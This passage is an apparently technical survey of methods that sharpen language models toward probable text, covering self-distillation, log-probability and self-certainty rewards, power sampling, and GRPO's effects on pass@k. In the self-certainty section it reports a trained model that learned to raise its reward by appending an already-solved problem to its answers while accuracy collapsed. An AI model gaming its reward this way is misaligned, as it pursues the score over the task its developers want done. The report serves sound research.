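They report gains on other tasks too, but some of these are weak evidence of better reasoning. On GPQA, a set of hard four-option science questions, training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 10.0% to 27.5%, but random guessing would score 25%. The original model presumably often failed to give a usable answer, and training on probable replies fixed that.

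### Training without selection, and over several rounds

A model can also improve by training on its own replies without selecting the most probable ones. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had models write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems. They removed only empty replies and single-line stubs, then fine-tuned on the rest without running any of the code. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's accuracy on a benchmark of recent programming problems rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Tuning the original model's sampling temperature raised it only to 43.5%. Pass@5, the chance that at least one of five samples is correct, rose from 53.5% to 71.6%, so the model had not just settled on one way to solve each problem.

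The researchers reshaped the distribution before sampling. In a search over settings for the same model, the best run used a temperature of 2.0 but sampled only from the ten most probable tokens at each step. The cutoff removes absurd tokens, and the high temperature makes the probabilities of the plausible ones more even. They argue that both are necessary for code, because some positions allow only one sensible token while others offer a choice between algorithms. Favouring the most probable whole text would also remove absurd tokens, but it would narrow the choice of algorithm.

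*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) explains why training on a model's own samples should change nothing on average if developers neither reshape the sampling distribution nor select among the samples. Training on a sample raises its probability and, because probabilities must add up to 1, lowers the probability of others. If texts appear exactly as often as the model predicts, these changes cancel out on average. Any consistent change must therefore come from how developers sample, select or train.

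They traced such changes through five rounds with Qwen3-1.7B. In each round, they fine-tuned the model on its own answers to 3,000 trivia questions. Over the first four rounds, the average entropy per token of those answers fell by 60%, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats. Most of the fall came from training on each answer twice, and the rest from top-p sampling, which excludes improbable tokens. In a single run without either, entropy stayed flat.

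This complicates the results of Huang and colleagues. They trained Phi-3.5-Mini for 30 passes over the selected replies, and that much repetition could sharpen a model by itself. Their comparison of the trained model with greedy decoding from the original does not separate the effects of selection and repetition. Training a second model for 30 passes on randomly chosen samples would separate them.

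In the experiment by Sumit and colleagues, accuracy on a separate set of 600 multiple-choice questions barely changed over the five rounds, going from 57.3% to 56.7%. But on the 20% of questions where the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

Sumit and colleagues also ran the loop keeping the half of each round's answers about which the model was most confident. Entropy fell faster than in a control that kept a random half. After four rounds, the model retained about 47% of its original entropy, compared with 60% in the control. After five, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, measured from a calibrated start, while the control showed almost no gap. Accuracy was nearly the same in both. They treat this as a warning rather than an established result because it rests on one run.

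The selection in that run was also weak. That run selected among questions, not among several answers to the same question, and keeping half of the data can at most double the share of any kind of answer. One round of best-of-50 can multiply that share by 50, and five rounds amount to choosing the most probable of 312.5 million samples. Neither Sumit and colleagues nor Tomihari and Sato tested selection that strong.

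## Training with probability as the reward

Best-of-50 can multiply a text's probability by at most 50, but reinforcement learning has no such limit. The model writes replies, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes replies with higher rewards more likely. The updated model then writes new replies, and the process repeats for as many steps as the developer chooses. When the reward is the reply's own log-probability, the main restraint is usually a penalty for moving away from the original model.

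### From the reward to the power distribution

Call the original model p and the trained model q. The usual objective is the average reward of q's replies minus β times the KL divergence of q from p. With log p(y) as the reward, this is the average, over replies y written by q, of

log p(y) − β [log q(y) − log p(y)]

Collecting the terms in log p(y) turns the expression into

−β [log q(y) − α log p(y)], with α = 1 + 1/β

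The power distribution with exponent α is p(y)^α / Z, where Z is the sum of p(y)^α over all possible texts. Its logarithm is α log p(y) − log Z, so the objective equals −β times the KL divergence of q from the power distribution, plus the constant β log Z. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the power distribution is the q that maximizes the objective.

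A weaker penalty means a larger exponent α. In the LessWrong example, 10⁴ odd texts each have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, and 10¹⁶ normal texts each have a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. Raising these probabilities to the power α gives the odd texts 10^(6α − 12) times as much total probability as the normal ones.

| Exponent α | Penalty weight β | Share of odd texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no reward for probability | 0.0001% |
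| 1.5 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 1.75 | 1.33 | 3% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 2.25 | 0.8 | 97% |
| 4 | 0.33 | all but one part in 10¹² |

Almost all of the change happens between α = 1.75 and α = 2.25. If a developer got acceptable results with β = 1.33 and then lowered β to 0.8, the model would go from rarely odd to almost always odd.

This derivation assumes that the original model does the scoring. If the model in training scores its own replies, the reward is log q(y), and the objective becomes the average of

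(1 − β) log q(y) + β log p(y)

When β is below 1, the first term rewards low entropy. The optimal q then puts all its probability on the original model's mode, however close β is to 1. Training could also get stuck on some other text, because once a model writes one text nearly every time, any small move away from it lowers the objective.

### How low temperature differs

Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that sampling each token at temperature 1/α does not give the power distribution with exponent α.

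*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two-token texts in which each token is either a or b. The first token is a with probability 0.6. After a, the second token is a with probability 0.9, but after b, both tokens are equally likely. Ordinary sampling therefore starts with b 40% of the time. At temperature 1/2, the share falls to 31%, because the probabilities of a and b as first token become proportional to 0.6² and 0.4². In the power distribution with α = 2, it falls to 21%, because squaring the probabilities of whole texts widens the gap between "aa", at 0.54, and the two texts that start with b, at 0.2 each.

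In general, the power distribution gives each possible next token a weight of

p(token)^α × the sum of p(continuation)^α over everything that could follow

Low-temperature sampling leaves out the second factor, which is 0.82 after a and 0.5 after b in the example. Karan and Du argue that this factor helps with reasoning because it steers the model away from steps that look likely but lead only to many improbable continuations.

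The same factor also favours stopping. Nothing follows the end marker, so its factor is 1, the largest possible value. Suppose that one reply in a thousand is empty and the rest are 20,000 equally likely replies that all open with the same word. At temperature 1/4, the model would write an empty reply about once in 10¹² draws, because the only alternative to the end marker is a first word with probability 0.999. The power distribution with α = 4 would give the empty reply 89% of the probability.

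### Collapses under log-probability and entropy rewards

In *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried several such rewards on small Qwen2.5 models. They trained the models on the 7,500 training problems from MATH using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method. GRPO draws several answers to each question, seven in this case. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes the answers that score above average more likely. Developers normally reward correct answers, but GRPO can use any score as the reward.

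When the reward was the plain log-probability, the 3-billion-parameter model's answers quickly became shorter and its accuracy dropped sharply. The model being trained scored its own answers, and the penalty weight was only 0.005. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation across answers to the same question, so a penalty that small could outweigh the reward only if the log-probabilities had a standard deviation above roughly 200 nats.

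Zhao and colleagues then divided the log-probability by the number of tokens and trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The answers became too long, and training again became unstable. The two runs used different models, so they can't be compared cleanly, but the changes in answer length match the earlier arithmetic, in which a sum favours stopping and an average favours predictable padding.

The third reward was the negative entropy of the next-token probabilities, averaged over the answer. It is closely related to the second, because the average log-probability of a token sampled at a given position equals the negative entropy at that position. After a few updates, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the same character over and over, whatever the prompt. It had already given repetitive answers fairly often before training, so the reward could reinforce repetition from the start. The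 3-billion-parameter model took longer to degrade. Its accuracy rose to a peak and then declined steadily over two passes through the data, while its answers tended to grow longer.

### Self-certainty

Zhao and colleagues recommend self-certainty as the reward. Self-certainty is the KL divergence of the uniform distribution from the model's next-token distribution, averaged over the positions in the answer.

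Unlike entropy, self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it depends heavily on the improbable ones. For a vocabulary of four tokens with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.17 nats and the self-certainty is 2.1 nats. If the probabilities change to 0.997, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001, the entropy falls by only 0.14 nats, but the self-certainty rises by 1.7 nats.

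Training with this reward raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 54.4% to 61.2% on MATH500 and from 67.3% to 79.2% on GSM8K. GRPO with correct answers as the reward did slightly better, at 63.6% and 82.6%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems outside the training data, the self-certainty reward raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, while accuracy was 8.5% with the correctness reward. Random rewards severely degraded the same model, so the training procedure alone did not produce the gains.

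The 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K rose from 0.2% to 71.1%, but the starting score was low mostly because the model handled chat prompts badly, often answering them with repetitive nonsense.

Self-certainty also failed under some conditions. When the fixed original model scored the outputs, the trained model learned after about 100 updates to raise its score by appending a second, already solved problem to its answer, and accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the current model avoided this exploit. The theory of sharpening would suggest the opposite result, since a fixed scorer keeps the target in place. But a fixed target helps only if its highest-scoring texts are good, and here the trained model found high-scoring texts that were bad.

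Maximising self-certainty directly, instead of using it to rank answers within a group, also raised accuracy briefly before the model collapsed. The original settings failed from the start on a 7-billion-parameter model, which tended to solve the given problem and then begin an unrelated one. Zhao and colleagues stabilised training with a simpler system prompt, a lower learning rate and 16 answers per question.

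### Early gains and later losses

Self-certainty looked less stable in *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared it with token entropy and length-averaged log-probability on Qwen2.5-3B and two Qwen3 models, again using GRPO, the MATH problems and a penalty weight of 0.005. With all three rewards, accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then fell, eventually below its starting level. Some runs ended in a collapse, with a sudden drop in answer length. Qwen2.5-Math, which had already been trained on far more mathematics, kept improving.

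Much of the early gain came from formatting. The table shows how Qwen2.5-3B's answers to the 500 problems in MATH500 changed.

| Updates | Right answer, right format | Right answer, any format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

After 20 updates, a grader that required the right format would record 28 more correct answers, although the model had solved two fewer problems. By the 40th update, it solved another 28 fewer. The paper reports 235 right answers in any format after 40 updates, but its breakdown adds up to 261.

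Zhang and colleagues attribute the later decline to overconfidence. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning, tend to appear where entropy is high, so training that lowers entropy makes them rarer. Their frequency in Qwen3-1.7B's answers fell from 5.4% to 3.4% over 80 updates. However, their frequency in Qwen3-4B's answers hardly changed after the 20th update, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

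They also tested whether a model's starting entropy predicts how much it can gain from further sharpening. They blended the weights of a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, with those of its instruction-tuned version. Blends with a starting entropy of 0.49 nats or more improved substantially. Those at 0.44 nats or below, including the pure instruction-tuned model, were already more confident and improved little or not at all.

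The disagreement with Zhao and colleagues is hard to resolve because both groups trained Qwen2.5-3B on the same problems with the same penalty weight. Zhao and colleagues expected the system prompt to have a strong influence, so a small difference in set-up may be enough to make a stable run decline.

### Power sampling

Power sampling aims at the same target as a log-probability reward but leaves the model unchanged. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings method, a standard way to sample from a distribution whose total Z is unknown. Their sampler picks a random position in the current text y and rewrites everything after it to give a new text y′. It then computes

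[p(y′) / p(y)]^α × [chance of proposing y from y′] / [chance of proposing y′ from y]

If the result is 1 or more, the sampler keeps the new text. Otherwise, it keeps the new text with a probability equal to the result. Z cancels because it would appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the first ratio. With enough rewrites, the output follows the power distribution exactly, but long texts may need an enormous number of rewrites.

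Karan and Du set α to 4 and measured the accuracy of single replies on MATH500.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

They conclude that base models can reason nearly as well as models trained with reinforcement learning. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, power sampling did better than GRPO for all three models, but the GRPO models had been trained only on mathematics. Low temperature also accounts for most of the improvement in the table. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it provides 19.4 of the 25.2 points with almost no extra computation, while power sampling generates about nine times as many tokens as an ordinary reply.

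Power sampling also preserved variety. As the number of samples per question increased, its pass@k on MATH500 stayed above the GRPO model's and eventually matched the original model's.

The sampler's replies averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for ordinary sampling. This suggests that the sampler was not close to its target, the power distribution, which favors early stopping and should, if anything, make replies shorter.

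### Samplers as a search for likely text

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue that existing samplers do not reach the power distribution with a practical amount of computation. When they ran the Metropolis–Hastings sampler for 400 steps, it behaved much like a simple search that accepts whichever text is more probable. At larger values of α, it got stuck on highly probable texts.

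Talwar and colleagues also examined a faster sampler based on sequential Monte Carlo. It extends many partial replies in parallel and weights each by how well it fits the power distribution. When the weights become too uneven, it discards replies with low weights and duplicates those with high ones. In a run with 64 partial replies, the effective number fell to about 8 within 64 tokens, meaning a handful of replies held nearly all the weight. By the end, the remaining replies shared only six distinct beginnings. The log-probabilities of the final texts barely changed when α was raised from 1.5 to 4, although they should change if the sampler is following the power distribution.

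A much simpler method did nearly as well as sequential Monte Carlo. It samples 16 replies at temperature 0.25 and, after every 64 tokens, keeps the four with the highest log-probability and copies them. On MATH500 with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 70.0% and sequential Monte Carlo scored 70.6%. With the instruction-tuned version, both scored 76.9%. The gains from sequential Monte Carlo therefore seem to come mostly from finding likely text rather than from matching the exact target distribution.

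Another paper called *Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) gives some evidence that better samplers still help. Most positions in a solution fall in the middle of routine working, so a rewrite from a random position rarely changes the overall approach. The paper's version of Metropolis–Hastings more often rewrites from positions where the entropy has just jumped, which often mark a choice between approaches. It was more accurate than rewriting from random positions, and in most settings it beat best-of-n given at least as many tokens. This weakens the claim that simple selection is always as good. It doesn't show that the sampler reaches the power distribution, because a sampler that explores more widely is also better at finding likely text.

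### Power-RLOO

Talwar and colleagues tested the target itself by training models toward it with a method they call Power-RLOO. RLOO stands for "reinforce leave-one-out", a technique that compares each sampled reply with the average of the others in its batch. The training loss is the average of log q(y) − α log p(y) over the trained model's own replies, which is the expression derived above without the factor −β. Training starts from the original model at temperature 1/α, so the model only has to learn the factor that low temperature leaves out. They raised α in stages from 1.5 to 4, with 200 updates at each stage.

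The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed to very short replies, and they report no accuracy for it. The instruction-tuned version scored 78.4% on MATH500, compared with 75.4% for the original at the same low temperature, and its accuracy on GPQA rose from 35.1% to 41.0%. These were the best results of any method they tried on that model. Phi-3.5-Mini gained nothing on GPQA and 1.9 points on MATH500, less than the 4.9 it gained from sequential Monte Carlo.

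Talwar and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning protects a model by teaching it how long a reply should be. They also conclude that the inexact samplers avoid the collapse because they never reach the target, much like beam search in translation.

It is less clear whether the instruction-tuned model reached the target. The loss equals the KL divergence from the power distribution minus log Z, and Z is unknown, so a falling loss shows that the model is getting closer to the target but not how far away it still is. In the LessWrong example with α = 4, a model that wrote only normal texts would have a loss of 110.5 nats, while the true power distribution has a loss of 82.9. Training would be unlikely to close that gap, because the model learns only from texts it samples, and it would almost certainly never sample a text with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. The base model's short replies were presumably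 common enough to be sampled. The instruction-tuned model may have equally bad texts that are too rare to be sampled during training.

The variety of the instruction-tuned model's outputs also depended on the exponent. At α = 1.5, its pass@k for large k was higher than before training, so it produced correct answers that it had rarely produced before. Larger exponents lowered pass@k.

### On-policy power distillation

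Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, some of whom had developed the sequential Monte Carlo sampler, got much better results from training on the sampler's output. Their method, on-policy power distillation, does not use known correct answers. The model being trained writes 16 candidate answers to each question at temperature 1/4. A frozen copy of the original model scores them in blocks of 64 tokens, and the sampler discards or duplicates partial answers according to their weights. The model then trains on the finished answers, with more weight on those that better fit the target.

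They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps, with two GSM8K questions at each step.

| Test and temperature | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500, temperature 1 | 50.3% | 73.3% |
| MATH500, temperature 1/4 | 70.1% | 78.5% |
| GSM8K, temperature 1 | 59.3% | 86.5% |
| GSM8K, temperature 1/4 | 76.1% | 91.1% |

The headline gain of 23 points on MATH500 was measured at temperature 1. At the lower temperature, the gain was 8.4 points, which is a fairer measure of what training added because lowering the temperature requires no training. Two more runs with different random seeds gave similar results. Training did not reduce variety at temperature 1, where pass@4 on MATH500 rose from 82.0% to 88.5%. Qwen3-8B-Base gained 12.8 points on MATH500 at temperature 1, and a model already trained on correctness rewards gained 4.4.

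The method has two safeguards against the collapses described above. One removes the advantage of stopping early. An unfinished answer loses weight with each uncertain token, while a finished one normally keeps its weight. Suppose unfinished answers lose an average of 0.3 nats per token. An answer that stopped after 40 tokens would be 60 nats ahead by the time the others reached 240, and the sampler would discard all the others. The researchers therefore apply the same average loss to finished answers for each token the unfinished ones add. This departs from the exact power distribution, which favours short texts, but that preference caused the base model's collapse in the Power-RLOO experiment.

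The other safeguard, the token-level anchor, is an extra loss term that keeps the model's next-token probabilities near those of the original model at temperature 1/4. It heavily penalises the model for giving little probability to a token that is likely under the original at that temperature. This discourages the model from putting all of its probability on one answer.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B did best without the anchor. With it, accuracy at temperature 1 reached only 64.0%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, needed the anchor. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 49.3% to 52.5% with the anchor and fell to 47.8% without it. Before training, lowering the temperature raised accuracy by 19.9 points for the Qwen model and 0.6 for Llama. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues propose measuring this gain as a quick test of whether a model needs the anchor. The test agrees with the finding in *No Free Lunch* that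 models with low entropy have little to gain, but it is based on only a few models.

Training also stopped well short of the target exponent of 4. In a separate experiment with a smaller student model, the researchers estimated the exponent the student had reached by comparing its next-token probabilities before and after training. It was about 2.0 without the anchor and between 1.2 and 1.3 with it. The main run used only 9,600 answers, so a text that appears once in a million draws would have had about a 1% chance of appearing at all.

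These results don't directly contradict the collapse that Talwar and colleagues saw, because the two groups used different base models and losses and treated short answers differently. Running Power-RLOO with the same penalty for stopping early would show whether the penalty explains the different results.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also found that the sampler's weights did not help choose among finished answers. In all 11 measurements, correct answers' share of the weight was within 0.5 points of their share of the answers. The whole benefit came from discarding partial answers. The researchers infer that ranking complete answers by probability should not help, but this seems too broad, since Huang and colleagues found that it often did. The sampler has already selected repeatedly by the time answers are finished, so those answers may differ too little for another round of selection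 to matter.

### Harm to majority voting

All of these accuracy figures are for single replies. Sharpening can make a majority vote worse even when it makes the average reply better.

Suppose a model can reach the right answer through three solutions, each with a probability of 10%, and a particular wrong answer through one solution with a probability of 14%. The other 56% is spread over 56 different wrong answers at 1% each. In a large sample, the right answer wins the vote by 30% to 14%. Under the power distribution with α = 4, the 1% answers almost vanish and the right answer's share rises to 44%, so a single reply is more likely to be right than before. But the single wrong solution now has 56%, because 0.14⁴ is larger than 3 × 0.1⁴, so the wrong answer now wins the vote.

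Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found this pattern in practice. They drew eight ordinary replies per problem from three models of 4 to 9 billion parameters and weighted each reply by the cube of its probability. Since ordinary samples appear in proportion to their probability, this weighting approximates a vote under the power distribution with α = 4. It lowered accuracy in seven of nine combinations of model and test.

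All six combinations that used a vote on mathematics or physics answers got worse, by 1.8 to 18.5 points. The other three used programming tests, which have no short answer to count, so the method picks a program similar to many of the others. Two models improved on these tests and one got worse. In one representative setting, the average share of weight on correct answers rose from 43% to 46%. But on the same problems, the correct answer went from an average of 13 points ahead of the strongest wrong answer to 7 points behind it.

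The largest drop was for Nemotron-4B, a small model from Nvidia, which fell from 34.1% to 15.7% on a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems. Lost votes do not explain this drop, because the model scored 21.5% with a single ordinary reply. If one reply is 5 nats more probable than another, cubing the probabilities gives it more than three million times the weight, so the most probable of eight replies often decides the weighted vote. On this test, Nemotron-4B's most probable reply was apparently less likely to be correct than one chosen at random. Nemotron-4B also scored below a single reply on the physics problems, but the other two models still did better than a single reply on every test.

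The same exponent also affects some problems far more than others, so no single value suits them all. For α just above 1, Yang and colleagues show that the KL divergence between the power distribution and the original is about (α − 1)²/2 times the variance of the log-probability. At α = 1.1, the divergence is about 0.02 nats for a problem where the log-probability of replies has a standard deviation of 2 nats, and about 2 nats where the standard deviation is 20.

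Their alternative method weights each reply by its probability rank within each problem, and the weight stops increasing above the 75th percentile. This limits how much any one reply can dominate, however large the gaps in log-probability. The method scored higher than an unweighted vote on five of the nine combinations, the same on one, and at most 1.0 point lower on the other three.

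## Selection by correctness checks and reward models

Most developers who fine-tune a model on its own outputs select them with an outside test rather than by probability. An early example for language models is STaR, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues published in 2022. They had a model write out its reasoning for questions with known answers, fine-tuned it on the reasoning that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle. When the model failed a question, they gave it the answer and had it write reasoning that led to it. In the same year, Polu and colleagues applied expert iteration to theorem proving, with a proof checker as the test. Singh and colleagues followed in 2023 with a method called ReST-EM.

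Several ordinary features of training cause selection with an answer key or a proof checker to favour likely text. Under ideal conditions, selection would not have that preference, because these checks do not depend on probability.

### Keeping every correct sample

Let a be the chance that a random reply from model p is correct. If a developer samples without limit and keeps every correct reply, the kept replies follow the distribution

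p(y | correct) = p(y) / a for correct replies, and 0 for the rest

Keeping only the correct samples and fitting them exactly divides every correct reply's probability by the same number, so the odds between any two correct replies stay the same. Suppose a model solves a problem by a standard method 30% of the time and by an unusual method 3% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. After one round, the shares are 91% and 9%, still 10 to 1. A second round changes nothing, because every sample is now correct. Selection by probability would instead widen the gap in every round.

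Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for correct replies and a KL penalty of weight β has the same property, because its exact solution multiplies every correct reply's probability by the same factor.

Filtering out wrong replies can still raise the average log-probability of the outputs, because wrong replies are often less probable than correct ones. A higher average therefore does not show that training has favoured the more probable of two correct replies.

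### Losing variety through small samples

In practice, developers keep only a few correct samples per prompt. Variety can be measured as the chance that two random correct replies use different solutions. Suppose training refits the model exactly to k correct samples, so that it reproduces each with probability 1/k. Two draws from the new model copy the same sample with probability 1/k. Otherwise they copy two different samples, which were drawn independently from the old model. Each round therefore multiplies expected variety by 1 − 1/k.

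| Correct samples kept per prompt | Variety left after one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 75% | 24% |
| 8 | 88% | 51% |
| 32 | 97% | 85% |

The calculation assumes that each round samples from the latest model at temperature 1, that the model learns each prompt separately, and that training uses no outside data. Real networks generalise across prompts, so a model trained on one solution to each of 10,000 problems can still learn several methods. Restarting from the base model, as Singh and colleagues do, does not prevent the loss if the new samples come from the latest model, but mixing in the original human solutions limits it.

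This loss is random and does not consistently favour the likelier solution. If the unusual method has a 10% share and k is 4, it vanishes in the first round 66% of the time, but it is over-represented the rest of the time, so its average share stays at 10%. After enough rounds, each prompt has only one method left, which is the unusual one for about one prompt in ten. The model's solutions can therefore look varied across many prompts even when it has only one way to solve each problem.

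*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version in which the drift does favour likely solutions. In its model, a correct solution gets a reward of 1 if it appears at least once among N samples and 0 otherwise, because the developer does not know about solutions that never appear. A solution with probability p per sample has a 1 − (1 − p)^N chance of appearing. With eight samples, the standard method (p = 30%) appears 94% of the time and the unusual one (p = 3%) appears 22% of the time. Gai and colleagues call this selection bias.

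Their second result, reinforcement bias, applies when every correct solution is rewarded. Each solution's probability then rises in proportion to its original value, so likelier solutions gain more in absolute terms. Gai and colleagues present this as a further cause of sharpening, but a proportional gain leaves the odds between correct solutions unchanged. With β = 1, the two methods rise from 30% and 3% to 52% and 5.2%, which is still 10 to 1. If only the standard method appears in the sample, selection bias alone changes the shares to 54% and 2.0%, or 27 to 1.

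Yuan and colleagues kept only one solution for each distinct list of equations, so a common method and a rare one get equal weight if both appear in the samples. This works against the selection bias, but it cannot restore a method that no sample used.

### Low temperatures and hard prompts

Sampling below temperature 1 favours likely solutions even with unlimited samples. Suppose a single token decides which of two solution methods the model uses. At temperature 0.7, odds of 10 to 1 in favour of one method become 10^(1/0.7), or about 27 to 1. If each round samples at 0.7 and the model fits the samples exactly, five rounds raise the odds to about 890,000 to 1, although the checker treats both methods alike. Top-p sampling has a similar effect when it cuts off the token that starts a rare method.

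Drift also depends on which prompts end up in the training set. With 32 samples per problem, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time supplies about 29 correct solutions, while one that it solves once in a thousand attempts has only a 3% chance of supplying any. Fine-tuning on everything that passes therefore trains mostly on methods for easy problems, which may displace the methods that hard problems need. Capping the number of solutions per problem reduces the imbalance but doesn't help when a problem has no correct solutions. STaR's hints are one way to get solutions for such problems.

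GRPO's reward provides no training signal on problems that are easy or impossible for the model. When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, they all score the group's average, so the reward contributes nothing to the gradient.

### Rank bias in GRPO

Training may fail to make a rare solution more likely even when that solution appears and passes the test. He, Fried and Welleck (2025) found this in *Rewarding the Unlikely* with formal proofs, which the proof checker Lean can verify completely. They used GRPO to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model that writes such proofs, on about 9,600 theorems with 32 attempts at each, then tested it on 200 held-out theorems. Training greatly improved pass@k for k up to 16, but the trained model did worse than the original at the largest values of k, which went up to 512.

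He et al. looked for the cause in the attempts at the first 800 training problems. For each problem, they ranked the 32 attempts by their probability under the original model, then checked which correct proofs had become more probable by the end of training. The most likely proofs usually had, but the least likely almost never had, even though they had also passed the checker. They call this rank bias.

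Rare proofs matter most for pass@k at large k. Suppose training multiplies a problem's success rate by 1.2. If the rate starts at 1/2, pass@1 rises from 50% to 60%, but pass@512 stays near 100%. If the rate starts at 1/512, pass@1 barely changes, while pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%.

He and colleagues point out that the GRPO objective gives no reason to prefer likely proofs, and suspect that the preference comes from how the optimiser maximises it. This could happen in a simplified model where each possible answer has its own adjustable score and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. On average, one step of policy-gradient training raises a correct answer's score in proportion to p(1 − a), because likelier answers are sampled more often. With a step size of 1, the scores of the standard and unusual methods rise by 0.20 and 0.02, and the odds go from 10 to 1 to about 12 to 1. Ordinary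 fine-tuning on a fixed set of samples also shifts the odds this way at first, but they return to 10 to 1 if training continues until the model fits the samples. In reinforcement learning, the samples come from the updated model, so nothing corrects the shift.

Their main remedy reduces the reward for correct proofs that the model was already likely to produce. The most probable attempt in a group loses a quarter of its reward if it is correct, and the penalty shrinks to almost nothing for the least probable. Wrong proofs still get zero. They also tried taking more optimisation steps on each batch. GRPO stops raising an answer's probability once it has risen by a set percentage, so the later steps mainly affect rarer proofs that have not yet reached the limit.

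The original model solved 7,707 of the training problems with 32 attempts per theorem. Ordinary GRPO solved 7,860 during one pass through them, and GRPO with both remedies solved 8,065. The runs with both remedies also used a stronger KL penalty, but in a control run that change alone kept pass@k from getting worse without improving it. The changed reward slightly lowered accuracy on single attempts.

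Gai and colleagues apply a similar correction to both correct and wrong answers, subtracting a small multiple of log-probability from the scores of correct answers and adding one to the scores of wrong answers. In theory, the correction gives correct answers the distribution p(y)^(1 − γ/β), where γ is the correction's strength. This power distribution has an exponent below 1, so it flattens the odds that a probability reward would sharpen. On five sets of mathematics problems, the method improved on GRPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points at pass@1 and by 0.5 to 6.7 points at pass@64.

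Penalising wrong answers may be safer than rewarding correct ones. *CoRPO* (2025) cites experiments in which training only on penalties for wrong answers improved pass@k at every k, while reinforcing only correct answers reduced variety. In the softmax model, raising the score of a sampled correct answer lowers the probability of correct answers that were not sampled, and lowering the score of a wrong answer raises it. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains only on correct answers, so it cannot penalise wrong ones.

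### The dispute over pass@k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that losses at large k are general. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with correctness rewards on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models solved more problems at small k, but the original models caught up, usually within tens or hundreds of samples, and then overtook them.

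In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, drawing eight answers to each, and tested it on 821 others.

| Updates | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
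| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The last 300 updates raised pass@1 on the test problems by 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. Early updates lowered pass@256 much less. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on the same problems, pass@256 ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, and three algorithms matched or slightly beat the original model's 69.1%. The length of training may therefore matter more than the choice of algorithm.

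A higher average pass@1 can hide such losses. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 30% to 90% and lowers it on another from 1% to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 96% to 61%.

Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training adds no new reasoning and only makes a model's existing solutions easier to sample. On the 2024 AIME, a US high-school math contest, the original model solved 23 problems, which included all 19 that the trained model solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the original had solved 19 of those. They also found that the trained model's answers to two AIME problems resembled the original model's more probable answers. This is consistent with a drift toward likely text, but two problems is a small sample, and filtering out wrong answers could produce the same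 pattern.

Lower entropy explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the original's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original's. Drawing 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 also helped a little, as expected from the small-sample argument, although that run was shorter. A very weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.001) lowered pass@128, whereas the much stronger penalty used by He and colleagues (0.1) protected it.

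One reply is that, with hundreds of attempts, a model may reach the right number through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. By that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its original at every k up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and manually checked the reasoning for the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing also cannot easily explain the results on programs and formal proofs, where passing by luck is much harder.

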